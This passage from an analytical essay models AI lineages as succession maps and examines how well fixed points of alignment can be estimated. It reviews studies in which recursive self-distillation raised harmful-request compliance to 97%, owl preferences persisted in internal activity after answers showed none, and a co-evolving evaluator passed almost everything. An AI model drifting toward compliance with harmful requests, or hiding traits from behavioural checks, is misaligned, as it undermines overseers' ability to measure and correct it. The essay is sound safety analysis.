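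The first rewrite may also differ from the others, because only the first model receives a text written by a person. Suppose that the first rewrite keeps 0.7 of the starting score and adds 3, and that the other 49 together multiply the result by 0.87, moving it toward 0. The regression finds a slope of 0.61 and an intercept of 2.61, which puts the attractor at 6.7 instead of 0. The formula is wrong here because it treats the output of one chain as a human text that starts another.

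### Models trained on their own output

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports an experiment in which the models themselves change. Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety and quality when models train on text that earlier models produced. The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on them to produce the next one. They ran each condition for ten generations with five random seeds.

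Every generation restarted from the same base model rather than the previous generation's weights. Each new model therefore began with the base model's habits and could inherit traits only through the text. Restarting keeps the process constant across generations, as the succession map assumes. If developers instead kept training the parent's weights, traits could also pass through those weights, which could raise the retention factor.

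After ten generations without filtering, the five seeds gave similar results. The Zipf exponent, which measures how steeply word frequency falls from common to rare words, was between 0.80 and 0.84, and the share of regular word forms in a test set of English verbs was between 0.85 and 0.89. Guo and colleagues conclude that these narrow ranges confirm "convergence to a well-defined attractor".

Their own estimates of the convergence rate suggest that the models had not reached the fixed point. They fitted an exponential decay to the change per generation and obtained a rate of about 0.18, which corresponds to a retention factor of 0.84. At that rate, about 17% of the original distance (e^(−1.8)) remains after ten generations. When they kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on comprehension tests, the rate was 0.09, which leaves 41% after ten generations. They predict that the unfiltered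 models will cover 95% of the distance by generation 17. An appendix gives 25 to 30 generations for full convergence, which is compatible with the same rate if full convergence means covering at least 99% of the distance. Both predictions lie beyond the last generation they observed.

The destination is therefore an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the rate λ. After ten generations, the distance still to go, as a multiple of the distance already covered, is

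1/(e^(10λ) − 1).

For the unfiltered LLaMA-2 models, the Zipf exponent had fallen by 0.25, from 1.07 to 0.82. Here is where it would settle:

| Decay rate λ | Distance to go, relative to distance covered | Long-run Zipf exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

Rates between 0.06 and 0.12 thus leave anything from 1.2 to 0.4 times the observed change still to come.

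The published averages also slow down less than a rate of 0.18 implies. At that rate, the change over generations 5 to 10 should be 41% of the change over the first five. The next table gives the actual percentages for LLaMA-2 without filtering. If the changes shrink by a constant factor, this percentage also determines the decay rate and the long-run level:

| Measure | Start | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Second change relative to first | Implied rate | Implied long-run level |
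|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf exponent | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 79% | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Active vocabulary (words) | 28,412 | 19,863 | 14,209 | 66% | 0.08 | 3,200 |
| Regularity, English | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| Regularity, Turkish | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 82% | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| Regularity, German | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 120% | none | none |

Regularity is a proportion and cannot exceed 1, so the fitted levels for English and Turkish are impossible. For German, the increase in regularity was still accelerating. These scores must level off eventually, but a straight-line map fitted to three averages cannot show where.

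Even the possible levels are sensitive to rounding. The average Zipf exponents have two decimal places, so the figure of 0.93 for generation 5 could be anything from 0.925 to 0.935. With the other two figures held fixed, moving across that range changes the long-run level from 0.54 to 0.16. A regression on all ten generations and five seeds would give a better estimate, but the example illustrates how little curvature the data have.

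### What agreement between seeds means

Five lineages that start from the same text and go through the same process will follow similar paths if the noise is low, whether or not they are close to a fixed point. Suppose the Zipf exponent fell by 0.025 in every generation, with a step noise of 0.005. After ten generations, the five lineages would average 0.82 and typically span a range of about 0.04. This hypothetical process has no fixed point, yet it gives the same average and range that Guo and colleagues found.

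The measures were also still changing too fast to have settled by generation 10. Between generations 7 and 10, the average Zipf exponent fell by 0.02 per generation and English regularity rose by 0.023. At that pace, within two generations both would leave the ranges the researchers report for the attractor.

Changing the starting point gives better evidence for a common fixed point. Guo and colleagues trained models on natural text and on artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, then measured compositional systematicity, which is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Over ten generations, it fell from 0.41 to 0.31 with natural text and from 0.52 to 0.33 with regular text. The gap between them shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which is good evidence of contraction. If it shrank by a constant factor each generation, the retention factor was about 0.84.

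But the shrinking gap is evidence about *a*, not about the fixed point, because any constant push c affects both conditions equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Both scores were falling as they converged on each other, and with natural text the fall was still about 0.02 per generation at the end.

Systematicity also fits the straight-line map poorly, because the score changed direction. With natural text, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31. An observer who stopped after generation 3 would have predicted a further rise. A noiseless lineage with a single score and a positive retention factor can only move towards its fixed point, so something besides the current score must have influenced the next one. The same reversal occurred with regular text and with Mistral-7B, so it is unlikely to be a chance result of one run.

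The researchers have a theoretical reason to expect a fixed point. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning from the previous one's output, converges to the expectations the learners started with. Guo and colleagues therefore interpret the generation-10 state as the base model's implicit expectations about language. They acknowledge that nobody has established when fine-tuning is enough like Bayesian learning for the proof to apply. Even if the proof applies, it does not show that ten generations are enough to reach the fixed point.

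### A formula for drift during self-improvement

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) present a system for monitoring a model that repeatedly improves its own answers. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles each. After every cycle, the model receives a prompt containing an assessment of its latest answer and a request for a better one. The Goal Drift Index, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of the initial model in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. It does not measure their distance from an intended value.

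An appendix models the expected drift D with a recurrence. If q is the average gain in quality per cycle (the paper calls it μ, which here stands for the fixed point), the recurrence is

D(t+1) = L·D(t) + L·q.

It is a succession map in which L is the retention factor and L·q is the constant c, so the drift settles at L·q/(1−L). The average task gained 0.088 in quality and took 8.8 cycles to converge, so 0.01 is a reasonable illustrative value for q:

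| L | Long-run drift | Long-run drift if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9q | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 19q | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 99q | 0.99 |

Sahoo and colleagues treat drift above 0.44 as critical. With this value of q, drift would settle below that threshold if L is less than 0.978 and above it if L is greater. Whether the formula predicts critical drift therefore depends on the second decimal place of L, but they report no estimate of L.

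Their results suggest that no single value of L would fit. Average drift for code and mathematics levelled off at about 0.35 within three to five cycles. With q = 0.01, the formula gives a long-run level of 0.35 only if L is about 0.97. But drift starting from zero would then cover only 13% of the distance to that level in five cycles. Larger gains in the early cycles could explain part of the mismatch, though q would then not be constant.

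The derivation has a gap too. The paper defines L as a limit on how much drift a given change in quality can cause, but then uses it as the share of existing drift that survives a cycle. A system could have a low L in the first sense and still keep all of its past drift. The recurrence also implies that if quality stops improving (q = 0), drift falls back to zero and the model returns to its initial behaviour, which the experiment gives no reason to expect.

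The paper reports inconsistent figures for how many tasks converged. One sentence gives both 27.5% and 173 of 189 tasks, which is 91.5%. A later passage repeats 91.5%, the results table gives 91.0%, and a chart caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge.

Meeting the criterion would be weak evidence that a run has reached its fixed point, whichever figure is right. One of the conditions for ending a run is that quality changes by less than 0.01 in three consecutive cycles. Under weak contraction, small steps are normal even far from the fixed point. If a = 0.99, a noiseless score that is 0.9 away from its fixed point moves by only 0.009 in the next cycle and would count as having converged.

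### Traits that pass from model to model

Until recently, experiments on the inheritance of values stopped after one step. They concerned subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's output even though the output appears unrelated to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still listed whether such traits persist over several rounds as a question worth investigating.

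Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one trait for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each copy write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the numbers for the next generation.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate was 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

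The retention factor was not constant. If each generation had kept 55.6% of the previous rate, as the first did, the tenth would have mentioned owls in 0.3% of its answers. Between the first and tenth generations, the average retention factor was about 0.90, assuming the preference is declining toward zero. The first step differs because its teacher learned from text about owls, while all later models learned from numbers. Anyone who estimated the speed of correction from that step alone would have expected the preference to vanish many generations too early.

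The rates for generations 1 and 10 fit a long-run level of 0 with a retention factor of 0.90, a level of 10% with 0.85, or a level of 20% with 0.68. They therefore cannot confirm that the long-run level is zero, which is a natural guess because every student starts as a copy of a model without the preference. The rates for the generations in between add information, but each is based on 60 answers per lineage. This gives a standard error of about three percentage points for the three lineages combined, or more if answers to the same question tend to agree. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three teachers because a high share of their output passed the filter, and they caution that the decay rates apply to these chains and not to a typical one.

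Besides counting mentions of owls, they measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction that the training had moved other teachers. When they removed the model's default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal measure remained positive for every question. Someone who scored only the answers would have concluded that the lineage had reached zero. Over the ten generations, the internal measure also flattened while the rate of mentions kept falling. An alignment score based on behaviour could therefore suggest a different end point from one based on a model's internal state.

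Vo and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Roe and others, who tracked seven traits and also restarted from the base model in every round. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

Safety behaviour can move much further when each round continues from the last. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models to imitate the responses they would give if the prompt included a short extra cue. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. The training used 20 harmful requests that the original models refused or answered safely. With the cue "Excellent", the compliance rate on harmful requests in a separate test rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. With the cue "Do not help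 with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

Both models began as fairly safe systems, and the difference between them did not show in their initial scores. In the succession map, the cue changes the constant *c* and possibly *a*, so a seemingly harmless detail of the building process can determine where the lineage goes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the 97% and 94% figures from the stage of training at which the combined score on two tests of misalignment was highest. The figures are therefore not estimates of a long-run level, and the models may have been less compliant before and after that stage.

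Records of real model families are much shorter. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares the safety of eight released models in two phases. The success rate of attempts to elicit harmful responses rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Two phases give only one transition per family, which is not enough to estimate *a* and *c* separately. If the 8% rise for GPT models means 8 percentage points in one noiseless succession, the fixed point is 16 points above the first score when *a* = 0.5 and 80 points above it when *a* = 0.9.

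## Data and assumptions that would locate the fixed point

Released model families have far too few recorded successions to show where they are heading. To find out, a developer needs many more successions or an assumption that makes up for the missing data.

### Longer histories and extra checkpoints

Rearranging the standard-error formula for a settled lineage gives the number of transitions needed for a chosen standard error τ:

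n = σ²/(τ²(1−a)²).

Estimating the fixed point with a standard error of half the step noise requires 400 transitions at a = 0.9 and 1,600 at a = 0.95. At four generations a year, collecting them would take 100 and 400 years, respectively.

The formula also assumes that one map holds for the whole record. Suppose a = 0.95 and σ = 1, and a change in the training data raises c from 0 to 0.1 halfway through 1,600 generations. The fixed point moves from 0 to 2. An estimate from the full record would be near 1, with a standard error of about 0.5, although the fixed point was never 1. Dropping the older half removes this bias but raises the standard error to about 0.7.

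Scoring many checkpoints between one generation and the next does not reduce the number of generations needed to locate the fixed point, just as daily interest rates locate the long-run rate hardly any better than monthly ones. For a lineage with a = 0.95 and a step noise of 1, if a is known, the standard error of the fixed point after 20 generations is 4.47 whether the lineage is scored once per generation or continuously.

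Extra tests reduce scoring error. In the earlier example where scoring error was as large as the step noise, the apparent correction rate was 0.13 instead of 0.05. Averaging ten tests of each system would lower it to 0.06 if their errors are independent. Running one flawed benchmark ten times would help less, because averaging does not remove an error that every run shares.

### Starting on both sides of the suspected fixed point

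A laboratory that chooses its parents can avoid extrapolation. Suppose half of them score S points above some midpoint and half score S points below it, and the fixed point lies D points from that midpoint. The standard error of μ is then approximately

σ/((1−a)√n) · √(1 + D²/S²).

With a = 0.95, σ = 1 and 100 successors, the first factor is 2. If the parents score 10 and 20 points above μ, D is 15, S is 5 and the standard error is 6.3. If they score 5 points above and 5 points below μ, the standard error is 2. The one-sided design would need ten times as many successors to match that. The telephone-game experiment had some of this advantage because its human-written texts started from a range of scores.

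Two-sided starts can also bracket a fixed point without assuming a straight-line map or estimating a. If the successors of low-scoring parents score higher than their parents on average, and the successors of high-scoring parents score lower, then any continuous map has at least one fixed point in between. With a = 0.95, σ = 1 and μ = 0, the expected change from parents at −10 and 10 is half a point, and 16 successors of each would put it two standard errors from zero. From parents at −1 and 1, the expected change is only 0.05 points, so reaching two standard errors takes 1,600 successors of each.

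The laboratory has to build systems on the far side of the intended value, which may be dangerous, or impossible if the score cannot go below zero. Deliberately trained parents may also pass on their deviations differently from parents the lineage produced. In the owl experiment, the first students kept much less of their teachers' preference than later generations did.

Another option is to push a settled chain away from its level and see whether it returns. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) did this with language models, mainly gpt-4o-mini, that worked on their own output for 30 steps, inserting text into some runs and comparing each with an untouched twin. When the model added to a growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens (roughly 30 words) was enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster of texts from their twins. But two untouched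 twins also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. The insertion never raised that rate by more than about 32 percentage points.

Comparing twins separates a push's effect from noise, which helps measure how strongly a chain returns. But it cannot locate the fixed point, because c cancels from the gap between the twins, as it did in the comparison of models trained on natural and regular text.

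Thirty steps were also too few for some results. The share of runs that stayed in their new cluster seemed to dip with the largest insertions, but 73% of that dip disappeared when Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps.

### Repeated successions from the intended value

A laboratory can test whether a lineage would stay at the intended value, 0, by starting it there. When the parent scores 0, the successor's expected score is c + a·0 = c, so the average score of m independent successors estimates the drift c with a standard error of σ/√m.

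The sign of c already carries some information, because if a is between 0 and 1, the fixed point lies on the same side of the intended value as c. Finding its distance still means dividing by 1−a. To bound μ to within σ in either direction with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs

m = (1.96/(1−a))²

successors, taking a as known:

| a | Successors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 385 |
| 0.95 | 1,537 |
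| 0.99 | 38,416 |

Estimating a requires data from parents with different scores, because the successors of a single parent are not enough. An error in a shifts the estimate of μ by about μ·(error in a)/(1−a), which matters little if the fixed point is near the intended value. At a = 0.95, an error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 0.1 points if μ is 0.5 and by 2 points if μ is 10. Even an upper limit on a is useful. If the drift is at most 0.1 points in size and a is at most 0.9, the fixed point is within 1 point of the intended value. If a could be as high as 0.99, the fixed point could be 10 points away.

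This design takes less time than a longer history because the laboratory can train all the successors at once under one procedure, but it does not reduce the number of successions needed. With a = 0.95 and σ = 1, 100 single successions give a standard error of 2.0 for μ, and five chains of 20 generations give 2.1 from their final scores alone. The chains take longer but also test whether later generations follow the same map.

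A realistic version would use small models or brief fine-tuning, because nobody will train 1,537 frontier models for this purpose. It would depend on the assumption that the drift is the same at full scale.

Independence between successors matters too. Suppose a tenth of the step variance comes from something they all share, such as a batch of training data. That part never averages out, and at a = 0.95 it leaves a standard error of 6.3σ for μ however many successors the laboratory trains. (If the developers would reuse the same data in every generation, its effect belongs in c and is not an error.)

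### Pooling several lineages

Pooling 20 lineages with 20 transitions each, all with a = 0.95 and the same fixed point, would give a standard error of σ, compared with 4.47σ for a single lineage. But developers use different data and training objectives, so their lineages may well have different fixed points, in which case pooling estimates the average. If half the lineages settle at −10 and half at 10, the pooled estimate is close to 0, and an analyst who applied it to any one lineage would wrongly conclude that the lineage was well aligned.

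Partial pooling allows for such differences. Suppose the fixed points vary between lineages with standard deviation ν, and the analyst knows ν and the average fixed point. With σ = 1, the uncertainty about one lineage's fixed point falls from 4.47 to 0.98 if ν = 1, but only to 3.3 if ν = 5.

Short records contain little information about ν. If ν = 2, the variance of the 20 separate estimates rises from 20 to 24. A variance calculated from 20 values has a standard error of about a third of its size, so the analyst would probably not notice the difference.

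Nor does averaging remove the short-record bias in a, which has the same direction in every lineage.

### How much a prior contributes

An analyst can add outside information about the fixed point as a prior. If a is known and the prior is normal with standard deviation p, the posterior precision (the reciprocal of the variance) is n(1−a)²/σ² from the data plus 1/p² from the prior.

With n = 20, a = 0.95 and σ = 1, the precision of the data is 0.05. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 has a precision of 0.25. The data therefore supply 0.05/0.30, or one-sixth, of the precision of the combined estimate. If the prior is centred on 0 and the data alone give an estimate of 6 for the fixed point, the combined estimate is 1.

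Here is the same calculation for other retention factors:

| a | Share of precision from the data | Standard deviation of μ after 20 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 1.49 |
| 0.95 | 17% | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.8% | 1.99 |

In the last row, 20 generations of evidence reduce the standard deviation only from 2 to 1.99. The resulting interval of about ±4 therefore comes almost entirely from the prior, but readers who saw only the interval might think the record had located the fixed point to that precision. Moving the centre of the prior by one point and repeating the analysis shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. At a = 0.95 the estimate moves by five-sixths of a point, and a developer could publish that figure beside the interval.

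### Why a flat prior on the fixed point fails

A flat prior, which treats every value of μ as equally likely so that no centre has to be chosen, fails when a is unknown and might be close to 1. For a given a, the range of fixed points that fit the record has a width proportional to 1/(1−a). The flat prior therefore gives a = 0.999 ten times the weight of a = 0.99, even if both fit equally well, because the range of compatible fixed points is ten times as wide. The weight between 0.99 and 0.999 then equals the weight between 0.999 and 0.9999, and each further interval of this kind adds the same amount, so the total is infinite and cannot represent a probability.

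De Pooter, Ravazzolo and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Near-Boundary Analysis in Basic Macroeconomic Time Series Models*, had this problem with 571 monthly values of the yield on ten-year US government bonds. With flat priors, the posterior had a "wall" at a = 1, and they reported the long-run yield as ±∞. When they required a to be below 1, the estimated long-run yield was 6.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.20.

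The standard error of the long-run yield is very sensitive to the retention factor a. With their restricted estimates of a = 0.9895 and σ = 0.29, the formula gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, small enough for the yield estimate to be usable. With their unrestricted estimate of a = 0.9992, less than 0.01 higher, the standard error is 15 percentage points and the yield estimate is useless.

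Requiring a to be below 1 does not fully solve the problem, because the infinite weight lies just below 1. De Pooter and colleagues discuss keeping a at least η away from 1, but accept that the choice of η is subjective. They also warn that a standard simulation method can produce results even when the posterior is not a valid distribution.

The restricted model forecast bond yields slightly better than a random walk with drift at horizons of up to 12 months. This is weak support for the estimated long-run level because, with a = 0.9895, the yield covers only 12% of its distance to that level in a year.

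Confining μ to a finite range creates a different difficulty. Schotman and Van Dijk (1991), in *A Bayesian analysis of the unit root in real exchange rates*, proved that if every value of μ in the range is equally likely, the odds in favour of a = 1 grow without limit as the range widens, whatever the data. When a is below 1, widening the range adds values of μ that fit the data badly, which lowers the average fit. The fit for a = 1 doesn't change, because μ then has no effect on the scores.

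Their solution is a prior for μ that depends on a. It is centred on the first observation, and its standard deviation is the stationary spread, σ/√(1−a²). With σ = 1, this is 3.2 at a = 0.95 and 7.1 at a = 0.99, so the prior gets weaker as the data become less informative. They applied it to eight real exchange rates. Two standard tests could not distinguish any of these rates from a random walk. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of a random walk was 28% for the French franc against the German mark and 74% for the yen against the dollar. The other six were between 43% and 61%.

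An analyst might reasonably treat the first observation of an exchange rate as typical. The first system in an AI lineage is less likely to be typical, because its developers may have worked hard to bring it to the intended value. Centring the prior for the fixed point on that system's value assumes that the succession process converges nearby. In the earlier example, the travelling lineage has a = 0.95 and starts 100σ from its fixed point, so the fixed point would lie 31 prior standard deviations from the prior's centre.

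### Vague priors on a and c

Vague priors on a and c don't avoid the problem, because they imply a definite prior for the fixed point, μ = c/(1−a). Suppose a is uniform between 0 and 1 and c is independently uniform between −1 and 1. Then μ has a 50% chance of being within 1 point of the intended value and a 5% chance of being more than 10 points away. An analyst who chose these ranges to appear neutral would have started with a fairly optimistic view of where the fixed point lies. Doubling the range for c doubles these distances to 2 and 20 points.

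Under these priors, how far the fixed point can be from the intended value also depends on the speed of correction. The distance is at most 2 points at a = 0.5, but it can be 100 points at a = 0.99.

Schotman and Van Dijk call independent priors for a and c "problematic" because c becomes a steady drift at a = 1. To make a driftless random walk the limiting case, the prior has to shrink c towards zero as a approaches 1.

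If the range for c has no limits, distant fixed points seem more plausible than they should. *Priors for the Long Run* (2018), a European Central Bank working paper on forecasting models, traces this to the usual practice of treating the first observations as given. The likelihood then does not penalise long-run levels far from where the series began, and the fitted model tends to attribute too much of the record to predictable movement towards one of them. In an AI lineage, a few generations of random drift could be mistaken for the start of movement towards a distant fixed point.

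### Steady-state priors

Economists have a good reason to use informative priors on the fixed point, which they call the steady state. They usually claim to know it relatively well, as *Steady-state priors for vector autoregressions* (Villani, 2009) observed, but the standard Bayesian models had no direct way to include that knowledge. Villani's model treats the steady state as a parameter with its own prior. *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2025) reports that many studies have found this substantially improves forecasts, and that central banks routinely use the model. Sweden's central bank is one of them, according to *A Flexible Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregression with a Steady-State Prior* (2019).

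Gustafsson and Villani acknowledge that as a process approaches a = 1, the data identify the steady state more weakly and the prior dominates. They add that this has not worried practitioners, because people choose the model when they have strong prior information.

One of their simulations used 100 observations of two linked series, with a prior standard deviation of either 10 or 0.5 for each steady state. The slowest direction had a retention factor of 0.79 in the first data set and 0.96 in the second. For a single lineage of about that length, with σ = 1 and the tighter prior, the data would supply about half of the posterior precision at a retention factor of 0.79 and about 4% at 0.96.

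Both priors in the simulation were centred on the true steady states, so it does not show the effect of a wrong prior. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the fixed point μ is 5. With a = 0.96 and 100 transitions, a typical 95% posterior interval for μ would run from about −0.8 to 1.2. The data alone would put μ at 5 with a standard error of 2.5, only two standard errors from the centre of the prior, so the analyst would have little reason to suspect a conflict between the prior and the data.

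The method of calculation can add false precision. Gustafsson and Villani tested a fast approximation that severely understated the uncertainty in the steady states when they used the weak prior and the slower data set. It was excellent for the other parameters, so an analyst who checked only those would have missed the problem.

Experts can also be wrong about a steady state, or the steady state can move. For American data, Gustafsson and Villani used a prior for the steady state of the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate that was centered on 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The rate stayed near zero for seven years after the end of 2008.

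The 2019 paper on mixed-frequency models notes that choosing a prior is relatively easy for variables such as inflation and unemployment but harder when earlier research offers no guidance. Alignment scores are clearly among the harder cases. With a later refinement, the analyst no longer has to choose the prior's variance but still has to choose its centre. Centring the prior on the intended value, as one might with an inflation target, would assume much of what the developer wants to find out. Small lineages built in the same way and run until they settle would provide a better centre. If every generation restarts from one base model, that model's score is another candidate.

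### Making correction stronger

Developers can also change the lineage itself. Suppose they add an audit after each succession that removes a share k of the distance between the score and some level T, which the audit treats as correct. The retention factor falls from a to (1−k)·a, and the new fixed point is a weighted average of T and the old one:

new fixed point = (k·T + (1−k)(1−a)·μ)/(k + (1−k)(1−a)).

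If a lineage has a = 0.95 and μ = 4, and the audit removes a fifth of the distance, the retention factor falls to 0.76. If the step noise stays the same, reaching a standard error of σ/2 takes about 70 transitions instead of 1,600.

The weight on T in this example is 0.83. If the audit's target is the intended value, T = 0, the lineage settles at 0.67. If a flaw in the audit shifts the target to 3, the lineage settles at 3.2. The developers can locate the new fixed point much more easily, but its position depends mostly on the audit's accuracy. To speed up correction without moving the fixed point, they would have to set T equal to μ, which they do not know, so they cannot use a temporary audit to find out where the lineage would settle without it.

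An audit may also correct only what it measures, such as a model's answers, and leave a trait intact in the model's internal activity, where the owl preference persisted.

Correction can change without any audit. In Kaplanski's experiment with a single model, 400 tokens of inserted text left about 36% of runs outside their original cluster when the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters of its transcript, and about 50% when it kept the whole transcript.

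| Remedy | What it identifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Longer history | The lineage's own fixed point | a and c stay constant throughout |
| More tests of each system | Each system's true score, which reduces the bias in a | Scoring errors are independent |
| Parents on both sides of the suspected fixed point | a and μ, or a bracket for μ without a | Chosen parents pass on deviations as ordinary ones do; the map is nearly straight if the aim is more than a bracket |
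| Pushed chains compared with untouched twins | a, but not μ | A deliberate push fades like any other deviation |
| Repeated successions from the intended value | c, and the side on which μ lies | Successors have independent noise; finding the distance also requires a |
| Pooling lineages | The average fixed point | All lineages share it, if the result is to apply to one of them |
| Steady-state prior | μ, to the extent that the prior is right | Reliable outside knowledge of the destination |
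| Stronger correction | The fixed point of the new map | The audit corrects the trait itself and not only its measured signs |

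## Judging whether a stable lineage will settle near the intended values

Some researchers argue that AI succession will correct itself, because a roughly aligned system will help its developers make the next one better aligned. They are claiming both that the lineage will be stable and that it will settle near the intended values, and evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the other.

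A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves to that fixed point. If the basin is broad, developers don't have to get the first system exactly right, but the breadth doesn't show where the fixed point is. In the straight-line map with *a* between 0 and 1, the basin includes every possible starting score, whether the fixed point is at 0 or at 60.

### What the basin arguments claim

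The best-known version comes from Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible agent, in his broad sense, helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes and stay in control of it. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion would persist, whereas a corrigible agent would build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can predict that the overseer wants the approximation to improve. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

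He therefore claims that a stable region exists, that its basin is broad and that the region is in a good place. He supports the last claim with an argument about what a corrigible agent would aim for, which he describes as "not at all formal". The argument gives a reason to expect a to be below 1, but much less reason to expect c to be close to 0, because c includes every systematic bias from the building process, whatever the systems aim for. If each generation removes a tenth of the deviation but a flawed training objective adds 0.3 points, the lineage settles 3 points from the intended value, even though every system in it works to reduce the error.

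Christiano compares such a lineage to a walker at the bottom of a ravine, who is much safer than one on a balance beam. The walls limit sideways movement but don't hold the walker at any particular point along the ravine. Similarly, a lineage could correct some kinds of error quickly and others hardly at all.

He accepts that a large enough drift could disrupt corrigibility and end the correction. That risk also depends on where the fixed point is. Suppose that a = 0.95, σ = 1 and systems stop accepting correction above a score of 6. Under the straight-line map, a settled lineage centred on 0 has a 3% chance of being above 6 in any given generation, compared with 17% for a lineage centred on 3.

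In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) asks whether the overseer's preferences are the right target. People can be wrong about their own values, for example if they give too much weight to a current ideology or prefer advisers who confirm what they already believe. An overseer and a corrigible AI would then form a combined system with distorted values. For that system to converge on the right values, there would have to be another basin, around the values people would hold if they were not mistaken. Dai asks whether this basin exists and how anyone could find out.

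One reader of Dai's post asked whether there might be several stable outcomes, some very bad by present standards, and pointed out that people living in a stable outcome must find it acceptable, or they would correct it. This makes the fixed point harder to measure, because if the standards for scoring systems change along with the systems, the measured deviation can stay at 0 while the lineage moves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale example in which an evaluator and the skills it judged evolved together. Without fixed reference points for the evaluator, a report-writing test gave a pass in almost every case.

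*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more definite that the destination is full alignment. It argues that an AI is a manufactured object, so any mismatch between its goals and its makers' wishes is a design flaw. It also argues that an AI that is capable enough and already close to alignment would understand this and want to fix the flaw. The post calls the basin "moderately large" because the argument relies on only a few simple facts.

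Apart from the reasoning, its evidence is a set of answers in which GPT-4 agreed that people would want a misaligned AI to correct its goals. The answers show that the model could describe what its makers want, but a system can do that without adopting their wishes as its goals. The answers also don't provide an estimate of a or c.

A follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, sets three conditions. The AI must remain willing to change its goals, the changes must aim at what people want, and repeated changes must make net progress without leaving the basin. The post also accepts that the best goals might be definable only as a direction, with no exact end point. It is much easier to observe which way a lineage is moving than where it will settle. From a score of 30 with a = 0.95, a lineage that settles at 0 is expected to fall by 1.5 points in the next generation, and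 one that settles at 3 by 1.35 points. Both are improving, and they would look similar until they were close to their fixed points.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the released model families, a single change from one model to the next is compatible with widely different fixed points.

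In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) doubts that a lineage would stay in the basin at all. He expects developers to fix every flaw their tests can reveal while the most important problems remain unsolved. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They can stop the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test produces those stresses. Similarly, an AI that has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself would be in very different conditions from its early tests. Training against a visible fault might also remove the behaviour but leave its cause.

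On this view, the measured score could settle at 0 while the underlying trait settles elsewhere. Current methods correct some faults more easily than others. Anthropic has built automated alignment researchers with Claude Opus 4.8 that work on one failure at a time, with an objective benchmark to measure whether each fix works. Success there would be evidence of strong correction for faults that a benchmark can score, but it would not show how quickly other faults shrink.

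Gillen's own evidence is also indirect. He estimates the risk by imagining, in detail, flaws that would pass every test and cause harm later, and he admits this could be biased in either direction. A commenter objected that an AI might notice a problem as conditions changed and report it in time. Gillen agreed this is possible but expects most such changes to be too abrupt.

Experiments could help settle this disagreement. Researchers have estimated attractors for properties of text such as toxicity and length. But Max Harms, who has proposed training AI with corrigibility as its only goal, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

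In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic says that models might become aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have not, or that the rare misalignment in today's models could "compound as the models build their successors". It adds that developers may be unable to build the tools that would show which is happening. Growing misalignment doesn't necessarily mean that a lineage is unstable, since a stable lineage that starts at the intended value also drifts away from it if its fixed point is elsewhere.

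### Two lineages with the same stability

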